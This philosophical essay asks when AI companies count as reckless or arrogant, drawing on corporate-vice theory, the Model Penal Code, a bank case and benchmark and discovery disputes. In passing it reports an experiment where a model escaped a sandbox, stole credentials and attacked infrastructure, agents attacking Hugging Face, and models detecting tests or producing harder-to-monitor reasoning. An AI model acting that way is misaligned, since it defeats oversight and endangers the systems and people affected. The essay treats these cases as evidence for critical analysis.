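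Their main example of a vice comes from the philosopher Kendy Hess. The employees of a company called ACME all care about the environment. ACME decides to make steel additives, and one employee asks three departments for proposals. A second employee picks one and trims its cost. Others then change it to improve materials handling, raise efficiency, reduce workers' exposure, use nationally available chemicals and save money again. Each change is sensible on its own, but the finished production line steadily pollutes a local river.

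In Collins's callous company, the employees' own faults caused the harm. ACME's employees need not have such faults, and they may have been unable to foresee the combined effect of their changes. Baddorf and McKay still call the company careless, because its decision-making ignores environmental effects unless they are obvious. If a manager was responsible for ordering a final environmental review, that manager is partly at fault. Otherwise, the gap is in ACME's structure.

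Baddorf and McKay argue that ACME could have a stable disposition to carelessness even if one change fewer might have spared the river, because a careless company, like a careless driver, need not cause harm on most occasions. Conversely, if the employees cared nothing for the environment but followed a policy of checking for and correcting environmental damage, the company would have a virtue that none of them shared. Fricker's joint commitments could not explain this virtue, since the employees never committed themselves to caring for the environment.

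Some vices of companies may have no human counterpart. *Do Collective Epistemic Virtues have to be Scaled-Up Individual Virtues?* (2021) suggests that group virtues may be completely different in kind from individual ones. Baddorf and McKay allow for this, provided the group's trait has the same general form as a human virtue. De Ridder mentions a plausible case, a group's regulation of its own members. A person has no members to regulate, so a company that never checked what its departments were doing would have a fault that no individual could have in quite that form.

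### Vices, or only harmful structures?

Cordell would call ACME's way of making decisions harmful but not a vice. He makes this objection to Donald Beggs, who imagined a quilting group of elderly middle-class women. The group makes a habit of raising money for people with AIDS in the inner city, although it could have helped people more like its members. Beggs credits the group with "radical tolerance", even though no member has that virtue herself. Cordell answers that having a virtue of character requires being able to reflect on its value, which a practice cannot do.

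Beggs's defenders could drop this requirement by adopting Julia Driver's view that a virtue is a trait that tends to have good effects. But Cordell argues that they would then no longer need the group to be an agent, because outsiders could design useful practices into it that would have the same effects either way. He concludes that we should distinguish a group's structures from the motives people have in their roles, and call only the motives virtuous or vicious.

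Baddorf and McKay think they can meet this objection whether or not virtue requires reflection. Suppose that it does, at least in human beings. They ask us to imagine a spectrum from the sharpness of a knife to the virtues of a reflective person. A company belongs much nearer to the person, because some of its states work very much as beliefs and desires do, and because we respond to it with attitudes such as shame at being associated with it. They also suggest that members may reflect for the group. OpenAI's safety committee could do so if it examined how the company handles warnings and the company changed its practice as a result. The company's process of reflection would then include both the committee's reflection and the rules and computer systems that put its conclusions into effect.

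The suggestion that members can reflect for the group works better for a frontier AI company than for a quilting group, because the company has people whose job is to examine its conduct. If they find a bad tendency and the company keeps it, that tendency looks much more like a vice than a machine's design fault does. Cordell could still say that only the committee's members reflect, each in a role. But he and his opponents would then disagree only about where to locate the trait, and either side could tell ACME what to repair.

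Baddorf and McKay also give reasons for keeping the word "vice". We can disdain a bad character, but it makes little sense to disdain a flaw in an organisation chart. Someone who learns that she works for a vicious organisation may feel a horror that she would not feel about a system that merely had equally bad effects. These reasons show that the word is powerful, but they don't show that it is accurate. A better reason is that different combinations of structures and people can produce the same trait, which is known as multiple realisability. A reformer who merely removed the present combination might find that its replacement was just as careless, so it makes sense to start from the trait she wants the company to have.

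### Whose purpose counts?

Imitationism identifies a company's vices by comparing them with human ones. Collins instead draws on Aristotle to identify which traits are bad in a company of a particular kind. On this view, a thing's virtues and vices depend on its telos, the purpose by which we judge things of its kind. Knives are for cutting, so bluntness is a fault in a knife, though not in a spoon.

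Until the 19th century, Britain and the United States required corporations to have a social purpose, and some legal scholars still want companies to declare one so that people who deal with them know what they are signing up for. Collins rejects self-chosen purposes as a standard for judging a company's traits. If a company looked for guidance to a purpose it chose itself, its reasoning would be circular. And if its purpose is whatever its past actions have made it, the company cannot fail to live up to it. She adds that people do not choose which of their traits are vices either, so a swindler is dishonest even if swindling is his plan in life.

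Her point about past actions does not apply to a purpose that a company announces in advance, because the company can fall short of that purpose and outsiders can object when it does. But the company can also change its stated purpose. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) lists six wordings from OpenAI's tax filings for 2016 to 2024. In the earliest, OpenAI aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and wanted to share its plans openly. By 2020, OpenAI had removed the part about sharing. In the 2022 and 2023 filings, the mission was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity", but in the 2024 filing OpenAI left out both "safely" and the phrase about financial return.

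OpenAI says it changed the words to serve the same goal. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, thinks it will be hard to hold the company's boards accountable for safety when the mission does not mention it. If he is right, that is a good reason to want a standard that the company cannot edit, under which carelessness that endangers people is a vice whether or not the mission mentions safety.

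Collins also considers a looser standard, that every company should have some social purpose. In one set of interviews, 24 business leaders overwhelmingly agreed, and thought that companies should choose the purpose themselves. She objects that this standard lets companies do almost anything. We expect a bank to do what banks are for, and taking up some other good cause would not excuse it for failing to do so.

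Her own tentative proposal is to ask which human good a company serves. She means the things that make a human life go well, such as knowledge, happiness and friendship. A bank might serve autonomy by giving people financial security, a school might serve knowledge, and a casino might serve play. A casino is therefore not inherently vicious, but it becomes vicious if it fosters addictions that have nothing playful about them. The proposal also explains why people feel betrayed when a company suddenly claims a new purpose. The goods are incommensurable, so more of one does not simply make up for the loss of another.

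### The missions of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's mission, as currently worded on its *About* page, is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The company describes artificial general intelligence as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Anthropic's mission, according to the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, is to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society.

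Neither mission identifies a particular human good. A benefit to all of humanity could be any good on the list, and Collins thinks one company is unlikely ever to serve them all. Anthropic's mission concerns how the world gets through a period of change, but does not specify what people should have gained by the end of it.

On Collins's view, we should look past what the companies declare and ask which goods they serve. We can often answer that for a single use of the technology. A tutoring program that left pupils less able to think for themselves would work against knowledge, much as a casino that fosters addiction works against play. But one general-purpose model can tutor pupils, write software, give medical information and find security flaws. When the goods it serves conflict, her proposal does not rank them.

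A company that habitually withholds its models' details may keep them from criminals, but it also keeps them from researchers. Whether this secrecy is a vice depends on whether the company exists to serve security or knowledge, and a general-purpose company can claim to serve both. A habit of releasing models quickly raises the same problem if a model helps patients but also makes some crimes easier.

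People also know from long experience what to expect of a bank or a school. Frontier AI companies are too new for that, and at least one, OpenAI, has changed a good deal. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Anyone who wants to say what such a company is for will be tempted to quote its mission, but that returns to the self-chosen purposes that Collins rejects.

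Her proposal does give a clear answer about catastrophic risk. People must be alive to enjoy knowledge, play or friendship, so a standing willingness to take unjustified risks with very many lives is a vice in an AI company, whichever goods it serves. The companies' missions don't excuse it either. OpenAI will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve the same outcome, so the mission alone gives it no reason to take risks just to get ahead of a rival. Anthropic's mission also concerns what happens to the world, whichever company leads. Either company could argue that it has to stay ahead because its rivals would be more careless, but that claim about its rivals needs its own evidence.

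For less extreme cases, the comparison with individual vices is more useful than the telos. We can recognise that someone is arrogant because she refuses to answer to anyone or accept correction, without a theory of what human beings are for. Similarly, we can find out how a company responds to correction before deciding which human good it serves.

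## When is an AI company reckless?

People who agree that recklessness with many lives is a vice may still disagree about whether a particular company is reckless. They may dispute what the company knew, how serious the danger was, or whether it had a good enough reason to go ahead. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, separates these issues. Under its definition, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. In the Code, "person" can include a corporation.

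### Awareness, size and reason

Awareness separates recklessness from negligence. A negligent person should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk but isn't, and his failure to notice it is a gross departure from reasonable care. Harm is a misfortune if the person was blamelessly unaware of the risk, or if he knew of it but had a good reason to run it and took proper care. A person causes a result knowingly if he is practically certain that it will happen. So an AI company can be reckless without expecting a disaster, as long as it knows there is a substantial chance of one.

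Some cases fall between awareness and ignorance. A company's managers might all agree that powerful AI is dangerous but never ask what a particular model could do to a hospital's computers. The Code links awareness to a particular result, so anyone who calls a company reckless should say which harm they mean. A company may be careful about biological weapons but reckless about break-ins to other firms' systems.

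No fixed percentage makes a risk substantial. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a statute modelled on the Code, acknowledges that it is impossible to define precisely which risks the law forbids people to ignore. Probability and severity both matter. A 1 per cent risk is trivial when a chatbot might give the wrong opening hours, but not when it might help someone kill thousands of people.

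Even a substantial risk can be justified. The commentary quotes the Code's Reporter, the scholar responsible for explaining the draft, who argued that people may create such a risk without being reckless if it serves a proper purpose. He gave the example of a surgeon, who may be right to perform an operation that will probably kill the patient if the patient would certainly die without it.

According to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, courts judge awareness subjectively, by what the defendant knew, but justification objectively, by what a reasonable person would do. An executive's sincere belief that a launch is worth the danger is therefore evidence that he knew about the danger, but it doesn't show that he was right to accept it. The fact that rival companies take the same risks isn't enough to justify the launch either, because the Code's standard is the conduct of a law-abiding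 person, not of a typical competitor.

### What a company knows

What a company is aware of is harder to establish than what a person is aware of, because a company's information is spread among many people. American courts have often relied on the collective knowledge doctrine, under which a company knows whatever its employees know between them. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, Bownes (1987) upheld a conviction by a jury that had been told to apply this doctrine.

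Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough made 31 cash withdrawals from one branch of the bank. Each time he gave a teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received a single cash sum of more than $10,000. Banks had to report cash transactions above that amount, but this bank did not report his. The jury convicted the bank but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers whom prosecutors had accused of helping. The trial judge had told the jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, then the bank knew all of it.

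On appeal, the bank's lawyers, including Laurence Tribe, objected that this instruction invited the jury to convict the bank for negligently maintaining poor internal communications. They denied that a corporation knows something when one department has half of the information and another has the other half. Judge Bownes disagreed, reasoning that large companies divide up their work, and therefore their knowledge, so a company cannot plead innocence on the grounds that no single employee had put the information together.

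This is a good reason to hold companies responsible for what their departments fail to tell one another, but it doesn't show that scattered information amounts to awareness. Suppose one engineer knows that a model is good at finding security flaws, and another knows that its test environment has an open connection to the internet. If they haven't talked, nobody has recognised that the model could break into other firms' systems, so nobody can consciously disregard that danger. The company may well be negligent for keeping the two engineers apart. But calling it reckless would ignore the difference between negligence and recklessness, so the bank's lawyers were partly right.

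The bank's conviction did not depend on pooled knowledge alone. The law punished only wilful failures to report, so the jury also had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". The judge told jurors to consider whether the bank informed its staff about the law, checked that they complied and acted on new information. There was also evidence that individual employees knew enough by themselves. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable but once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer".

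A better test for AI companies is whether someone whose job included acting on the danger, or warning those who could, had put the information together, rather than what everyone knew in total. A test report that the launch committee relies on can serve as a company's belief in de Rooij's sense, but a remark over lunch probably can't.

Companies should not be able to escape this standard by avoiding bad news. The trial judge also told the jurors that they could infer knowledge if a defendant had consciously avoided learning about the reporting rules. Likewise, if managers cancel a test because they fear the result, they can't later plead ignorance.

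### When a warning changes nothing

People may also accept a warning without working out what it means for their decisions. Fricker calls this inferential inertia. *When Being Believed Is Not Enough* (2020), a University of Maryland, Baltimore County notice for a lecture she was due to give, describes it as a failure, caused by prejudice, to think through the implications of new information. Much of Fricker's earlier work was about speakers whom prejudiced listeners don't believe. A victim of inferential inertia may be believed, but what they say leads to no further conclusions or action. Fricker treats it as a vice of institutions as well as individuals, and made it the subject of a chapter, *Institutional Epistemic Vices* (2021).

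An AI company could fail in a similar way without any prejudice against the person who gives the warning. Suppose a tester reports that a model can tell when it is being tested. The launch committee believes her and records the finding, but never asks whether the model's good results in other tests are still reliable evidence. *Institutionalized Testimonial Injustices* (Fricker, 2023) describes how an institution may value a target outcome so highly that this distorts its assessment of the evidence. That explanation fits this case better than prejudice does, and the committee's target could be a launch date. Calling this inferential inertia stretches the term beyond prejudice, but the committee fails to draw the conclusion in the same way.

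Whether the committee is negligent or reckless depends on whether any member realised that the other tests might be worthless, which the minutes of the meeting might not show. If none of them did, despite having all the information they needed, the committee was negligent. If one of them did and the rest approved the launch anyway without a good reason, it was reckless.

Ian James Kidd describes a similar pair of cases in *Epistemic Corruption and Political Institutions* (2021). Two government departments consistently publish inaccurate information about their own work. In one, the information systems are outdated and staff don't communicate properly. In the other, a newly elected government wants to suppress embarrassing facts. A reader could not tell from the publications alone which department was which.

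### What people at the companies have said

Statements about catastrophic risk can show what a company was aware of, but it matters who makes them and what they are about. In September 2026, an estimate circulated that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans within a decade. It came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The estimate is easy to mistake for Anthropic's own, but McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, attributes it to a researcher and not to the company.

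Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes Hubinger's post on X, in which he wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" But he gave the probability as his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that Anthropic has not officially adopted any such probability.

The post is still evidence that Anthropic is aware of the danger. The judge in the bank case attributed to the bank whatever an employee knew within the scope of his job, and Hubinger's job is to work on this danger. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one. His colleagues may think the probability is much higher or lower, but given what is at stake, even a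 tenth of his figure would be a substantial risk.

His estimate bears on whether it is reckless to try to build much more capable systems before anyone knows how to control them. It does not show that releasing any present model is reckless, because he later described the risk from today's models as low.

Published experiments can be better evidence about particular products. According to Financial Express, Anthropic published one in August 2026 in which a model trying to complete a task broke out of a simulated sandbox (a closed testing environment), stole credentials and attacked infrastructure. The experiment doesn't show what present models would do outside a controlled test. But the people who approve launches at Anthropic can read the results, so they could not plausibly call a similar escape unforeseeable. Their counterparts at OpenAI couldn't either, because OpenAI's agents attacked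 the AI platform Hugging Face earlier that year.

Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’* reports that Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He claimed that staff at OpenAI had not fully recognised what advanced AI might do, while people at Anthropic understood the stakes and raced ahead anyway. If he is right, OpenAI's fault is closer to negligence and Anthropic's to recklessness. But he is only one witness. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution" earlier the same month, so at least one of the company's most senior people seems to have understood the danger.

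Under Coxon's contrast, a company that studies a danger and talks about it openly also gives its critics evidence of recklessness, while one that pays less attention may look merely negligent. Treating a company as aware of a danger if it deliberately avoids learning about it removes some of the advantage of keeping quiet, and it would also help to recognize that negligence can kill just as many people as recklessness.

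### Ten launches at 2 per cent

A company can run a risk that nobody in it has considered, as an invented example illustrates. Ten teams each approve one launch a year, and each accepts a 2 per cent chance that its launch will cause a serious incident. If the chances are independent, the company's chance of at least one serious incident in the year is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18, or about 18 per cent.

Over five years at the same rate, the chance is about 64 per cent. No team approved either figure. Keeping the risk for the whole year down to 2 per cent would have required each team to accept only about 0.2 per cent.

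The launches may not be independent, since all ten models may fail together if they rely on the same monitoring software. In the extreme case, either all ten launches go wrong or none does, and the chance of any incident during the year is 2 per cent. At the opposite extreme, at most one launch goes wrong in a year, and the chance of an incident is 20 per cent. The expected number of incidents is 0.2 a year in every case, so shared software changes how the harm is distributed without reducing the average.

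Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the company knows all ten figures of 2 per cent, but someone still has to combine them. If that is nobody's job, the company is probably negligent, since the calculation takes a minute. If a risk officer reports the combined figure of 18 per cent to the board and the directors carry on without a good reason, they are reckless, even though the teams might have behaved identically in both cases.

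The higher combined risk does not by itself make the launches unjustified. Ten launches also bring ten sets of benefits, and if each was worth its own risk, all of them together may be too. This reasoning fails if every team credits its own launch with all of a shared benefit, such as staying ahead of a rival. It also fails if a single incident could wipe out the gains from the other nine launches.

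### Can the benefits justify the risk?

People who defend taking such risks can point out that delay also causes harm. If a model would help doctors treat patients or engineers fix security flaws, some people will suffer while the company runs more tests. This can be a good reason to launch when the risks are limited and the company has taken the precautions available to it. It is a much weaker reason when the risk is extinction, because no one would survive to benefit.

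A different argument is that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so a careful developer should build it first. Coxon, a critic, attributes this reasoning to people at Anthropic, who he says "believe no one else will act responsibly". If they are right, their position resembles the surgeon's, because the danger already exists and acting might reduce it.

But even a careful company can increase the danger by joining a race. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if the careful company wins and 20 per cent if its rival does. If each is equally likely to win, the overall chance is 15 per cent. If the rival would have taken more time without a competitor and reduced the risk to 12 per cent, the careful company makes everyone less safe by joining. If the rival working alone would have reduced the risk only to 18 per cent, joining helps. The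 company's own carefulness is not enough to justify racing. It also needs evidence about how its presence affects its rivals, and it has an obvious interest in interpreting that evidence in its own favour.

Coxon also accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". One objection to such a gamble, whatever the exact odds, is that the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. The surgeon's patient normally consents to the operation and has the most to gain from it, but most of the people a superintelligent system might kill have not consented, and some may gain very little even if all goes well.

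Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and we don't call every driver reckless. The companies' defenders could fairly use this example to reject the claim that every risk requires individual consent, which would rule out most of modern life. But pedestrians are protected by traffic laws that their representatives can change, most of them benefit from the roads, and one driver can kill only a limited number of people. A company that decides for itself what chance of human extinction is acceptable can't defend itself on any of these grounds. Approval by a public authority would partly answer the objection, though people in other countries could still complain that nobody had asked them.

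The argument from the careful developer seems to be the only one that could justify a risk anywhere near Hubinger's estimate. Since justification is objective, a company that relies on this argument owes outsiders evidence they can check.

### From a reckless decision to a vice

One reckless decision does not make a company reckless, because a vice has to be stable. Fricker requires an institution's process or ethos to be stable "counter-factually" as well as over time, meaning that it would have persisted in other circumstances too. She leaves open whether a trait must be blameworthy to be a vice. That question makes little practical difference for recklessness, because people who knowingly take unjustified risks with others' lives are normally to blame.

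Repetition alone may not show that a trait is stable in this sense. The Bank of New England's 31 failures legally counted as a pattern, but they involved one customer at one branch. They would reveal something about the whole bank only if other branches would have treated a similar customer the same way.

The bank's later conduct is more revealing. In August 1984 investigators told the branch manager and a head teller that the withdrawals were reportable, yet the bank reported none of them until the following May, after a grand jury subpoena. Bownes held that jurors could use this conduct as evidence of the bank's earlier state of mind. It is also evidence of the bank's character, because the investigators had given it a clear chance to correct itself.

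The same applies to the company with ten launches. If its directors see the 18 per cent figure and set a limit for the whole year, they have corrected a negligent practice. Approving the next ten launches as before, despite having seen the figure, would be reckless, and that recklessness would be an institutional vice if new directors would learn to do the same.

### Questions to ask about a particular case

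- Which harm is at issue, and does the charge concern a single launch or the wider effort to build more capable models?
- Before the decision, did anyone whose job covered this harm recognise the danger, or did people deliberately avoid finding out? In either case, treat the company as aware.
- If it was not aware, would reasonable checks have revealed the danger? If so, the company was negligent. If not, the harm was a misfortune.
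- If it was aware of a substantial risk, did it have a reason that would satisfy a reasonable person with no stake in its success? Without one, the company was reckless. If it had one and took proper care, any harm was a misfortune.
- Once the danger was clear, did the company change the way it makes such decisions? If it did not, and would probably do the same again under different managers, the fault is likely to be a vice.

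## When is an AI company arrogant?

A company that launches a product despite a clear warning may simply want the launch enough to disregard the warning. If it also thinks that nobody outside the company is in a position to correct it, it is arrogant as well as reckless. Arrogance can do harm even without a dangerous launch, because a company that resists correction gives people less reason to trust its claims about its products.

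### Superiority, entitlement and limitations

In *Intellectual arrogance*, Tanesini (2023) argues that arrogant people act in superior, entitled and irresponsible ways because of attitudes that protect both their flattering view of themselves and a dominance they have no right to. She means attitudes that are something like likes and dislikes rather than beliefs. A man can sincerely deny that he thinks himself superior and still treat everyone as if he were, so a company's modest statements about itself are weak evidence that it isn't arrogant.

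She describes two forms of the vice, superbia and hubris. People with superbia need to beat others to feel good about themselves, and they get angry when someone threatens their rank. Hubristic people are calmer and think of themselves as invulnerable. They behave as if they owed nobody an explanation, like Mr Darcy in *Pride and Prejudice*. A company with superbia would value a test result mainly for showing that it had beaten a rival, while a hubristic company might not bother to answer a critic.

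The philosophers Robert Roberts and Jay Wood, whom Tanesini cites, hold that arrogance is often a matter of claiming privileges or exemptions that one doesn't have. Tanesini's *Arrogance, Anger and Debate* (2018) gives an example that suits companies well: "the privilege of not having to justify one's claims". A company claims this privilege if it asks people to rely on a result but withholds what they would need to check it.

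Dennis Whitcomb and his co-authors understand intellectual humility, the virtue opposed to arrogance, as owning one's limitations. A company would do this by making it somebody's job to look for the limits of its evidence, publishing what that person finds and changing its plans accordingly. But a company may also fail to own its limitations out of inattention, so this account alone does not separate arrogance from negligence.

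Suppose an outside biologist tells an AI company that one of its published results is wrong. A company with superbia attacks her credentials. A hubristic one ignores her. A company that claims an unearned exemption withholds the data she asks for, and if one of its scientists agrees with her, it tells him not to get involved. A company that doesn't own its limitations may correct the error on its website without acknowledging it.

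Tanesini counts a corporation's defensive attitudes as arrogant when they support an illegitimate dominance, such as dominance gained by immoral or illegal means. Her account is difficult to apply to an AI company because we would first have to decide whether the company gained its lead fairly. It seems simpler to ask whether the company treats its supposed superiority as a reason not to answer to others, since a company that earned its lead can do that too.

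### Confidence and advertising

A company can be arrogant even when it is right about its superiority. Valerie Tiberius and John Walker, whose account Tanesini discusses, point out that arrogant people lack the entitlements they claim even if their high opinion of their abilities is partly accurate. A company with the best model in the world still has to explain how it tested that model. A company can also be very confident without being arrogant if it has good evidence and lets other people examine that evidence.

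OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 post that launched its flagship model, calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". But the post's own tables give Astra 61.2 on a general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and Astra also trails Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test. The post also reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The advertising slogan is a boast, but OpenAI published the figures readers need to discount it. Whether a boastful company is arrogant depends more on how it responds to objections than on the boast itself.

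### The arrogance of leaders

People often judge a company by its most famous executive. Collins gives the example of Tesla, which we might think is arrogant because we think Elon Musk is. She accepts that Musk's arrogance could be good evidence about Tesla, since he has so much influence there, but denies that it makes Tesla arrogant. To find what would make Tesla arrogant, we have to look at its own structures, procedures and ethos.

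According to Tanesini, psychologists often explain corporate arrogance by the attitudes of managers and executives. Related research on individuals finds that people whose high self-esteem is defensive boast more, react badly to criticism and overestimate how many others agree with them. Tanesini thinks we can call a corporation arrogant if its decision-makers' attitudes together amount to this kind of arrogance.

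But assessing only the managers would miss another case Tanesini describes. The current executives are neither arrogant nor secretive, but they have inherited a structure that doesn't require anyone to collect and audit the information the corporation owes to outsiders, so the corporation still evades scrutiny. Tanesini calls such a corporation arrogant in a literal sense. That seems right if its managers learn that this requirement is missing and don't add it, but "negligent" may be the better word if nobody has noticed.

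A leader's views are easily attributed to the company. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said at the GPT-6 Astra launch news conference that people may look back and date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about now, "and I think it might be about this model". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials. Brockman was speaking in his role, so his words are some evidence about the company, but they were a hedged guess that anyone was free to disagree with.

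### Astra and ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI formally claimed that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", meaning that the test has almost nothing left to measure. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which built the test, published two results on launch day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7 per cent with its Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a Provider Adapter harness.

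A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what the model can remember. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models, and the adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its company designed for it.

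OpenAI had argued for the more generous set-up before Astra came out. Its paper *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, and dropped its oldest moves when the record grew too long, so Sol had to work out each game repeatedly. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent with the two settings, which OpenAI uses in its own products.

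ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he calls general-purpose settings fair if they were not developed for the test and are open to all users of a company's API, as long as testers report them and the cost. OpenAI disclosed the harness in a footnote to its launch post. ARC Prize wrote that Astra "clears this bar", but added that it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. So OpenAI had reasonable grounds for the word "saturates".

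The comparison in OpenAI's table is harder to defend. It sets Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 for Sol and 30.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness, but the footnote mentions only Astra's settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison with Sol is 62.7 against 7.8, which is still an enormous improvement, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage repeated the misleading one. OpenAI must have known how much the settings mattered, because five weeks earlier it had shown that the same settings nearly tripled Sol's score and had advised anyone comparing models to use them.

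Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that its figures had changed. Astra's reported rate of hallucination, or making things up, fell from 4.2 to 2 per cent within hours and later returned to 4.2. Fable 5.1's score on a mathematics test went from 87.8 to 78 per cent and then back up to 83. Other changes favoured Anthropic, whose models' scores rose on a health test. OpenAI told Forlini that most such results vary by a few points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on testing at Snorkel AI, said that late changes are normal but that companies should report what they changed.

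Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the best score. They also complained that OpenAI's technical document does not give the number of items in its hallucination test. OpenAI told Forlini that it had briefly withdrawn the post because of a software bug, then blamed an internet outage, and finally said that it could not disclose the reason.

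A version of the post that includes the later health scores again gives Fable 5.1 its original 87.8 per cent, so OpenAI evidently does correct figures, even in a rival's favour. But it didn't tell readers which numbers had been wrong, as a company that owned its errors would have done. The uneven comparison with Sol looks more like superbia, since it makes a real lead look larger, but it could equally be ordinary salesmanship. OpenAI's shifting explanations to a reporter come closest to showing that it thought itself above correction, but even they don't show this.

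### Anthropic and the enzyme

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, some 950 AI agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. One of them found short, repeating pieces of DNA beside the genes for a known type of enzyme and a mystery protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it a "Claude-led discovery", and the company said its scientists had given "only high-level direction", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

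Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings, but had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key results with it. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says he has no doubt that the system was already known, and asks whether Claude found it by reasoning or learned about it from his work. Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published description, that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them.

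Both sides could be right about most of this. Anthropic could hardly cite an unpublished manuscript, and Claude may have found the pattern independently even if Mestre found it first. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work. Anthropic had also been open about the finding's limits. It said that the system's function was unknown and that earlier research had identified the underlying enzyme, while Amodei called the finding preliminary and mentioned a Stanford team that had described a comparable system.

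Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's answer, because its researchers did not describe the exact prompts they had used and only the company can inspect its training data. Publishing the prompts would be easy. Letting an independent expert look for Mestre's material would be harder, partly because other customers have a right to privacy, but the expert would not need to publish anything private. Anthropic did not claim the privilege of not having to justify itself by quickly denying an unproven suspicion, but it would be claiming that privilege if it refused even such an inspection and its only reason was that people should take its word.

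### How many cases would show a disposition?

OpenAI's presentation of its test results had been disputed before the Astra launch. In January 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which it had just shown off its o3 model, and had apparently told the test's maker, Epoch AI, to keep the funding secret until o3's unveiling. If so, OpenAI hid information that readers needed to judge the result. In July 2026, however, OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability. This is some evidence against arrogance, because an arrogant company avoids taking back public advice. It would be stronger evidence if the test had favored OpenAI's models rather than a rival's.

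Counting such episodes can make us far too sure that a company is arrogant, because reporters write about doubtful announcements and rarely about fair ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an arrogant company overstates 60 per cent of its major results, an ordinary self-promoting company overstates 30 per cent, and we start with a 20 per cent chance that a certain company is arrogant. Three overstated results raise that chance to about 67 per cent. But if the company also reported three other results fairly, the chance is only about 27 per cent.

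Overstatement is also weak evidence of arrogance because companies that aren't arrogant do it too. As with the Bank of New England, a company's response after an outsider has proved it wrong is better evidence, especially if admitting the error would hurt the company. Two or three refusals to admit such errors, over different products and under different managers, would be stronger evidence than a dozen flattering tables, and two or three prompt corrections would be good evidence against the charge. By that standard, Anthropic's case is a single unresolved dispute, while OpenAI's record is longer and more mixed. But these episodes all concern test scores, and a company that is defensive about its scores may still listen to warnings of danger.

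## How can careful people make up a reckless company?

Collins imagined a callous company of forgetful, miserly and selfish employees, so nobody would expect it to respond well to a warning. But even a company full of conscientious people can take risks that most of them would reject if asked privately. Social scientists have explained much of how this happens by studying students, banks and the American space programme.

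### A norm that most people would rather not have

Many companies have a norm of launching on time, though they rarely order their staff to ignore a danger. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines a social norm by what people expect of one another. A rule is a norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to, perhaps with penalties if they don't. The group follows the norm when enough members hold both beliefs and conform because of them.

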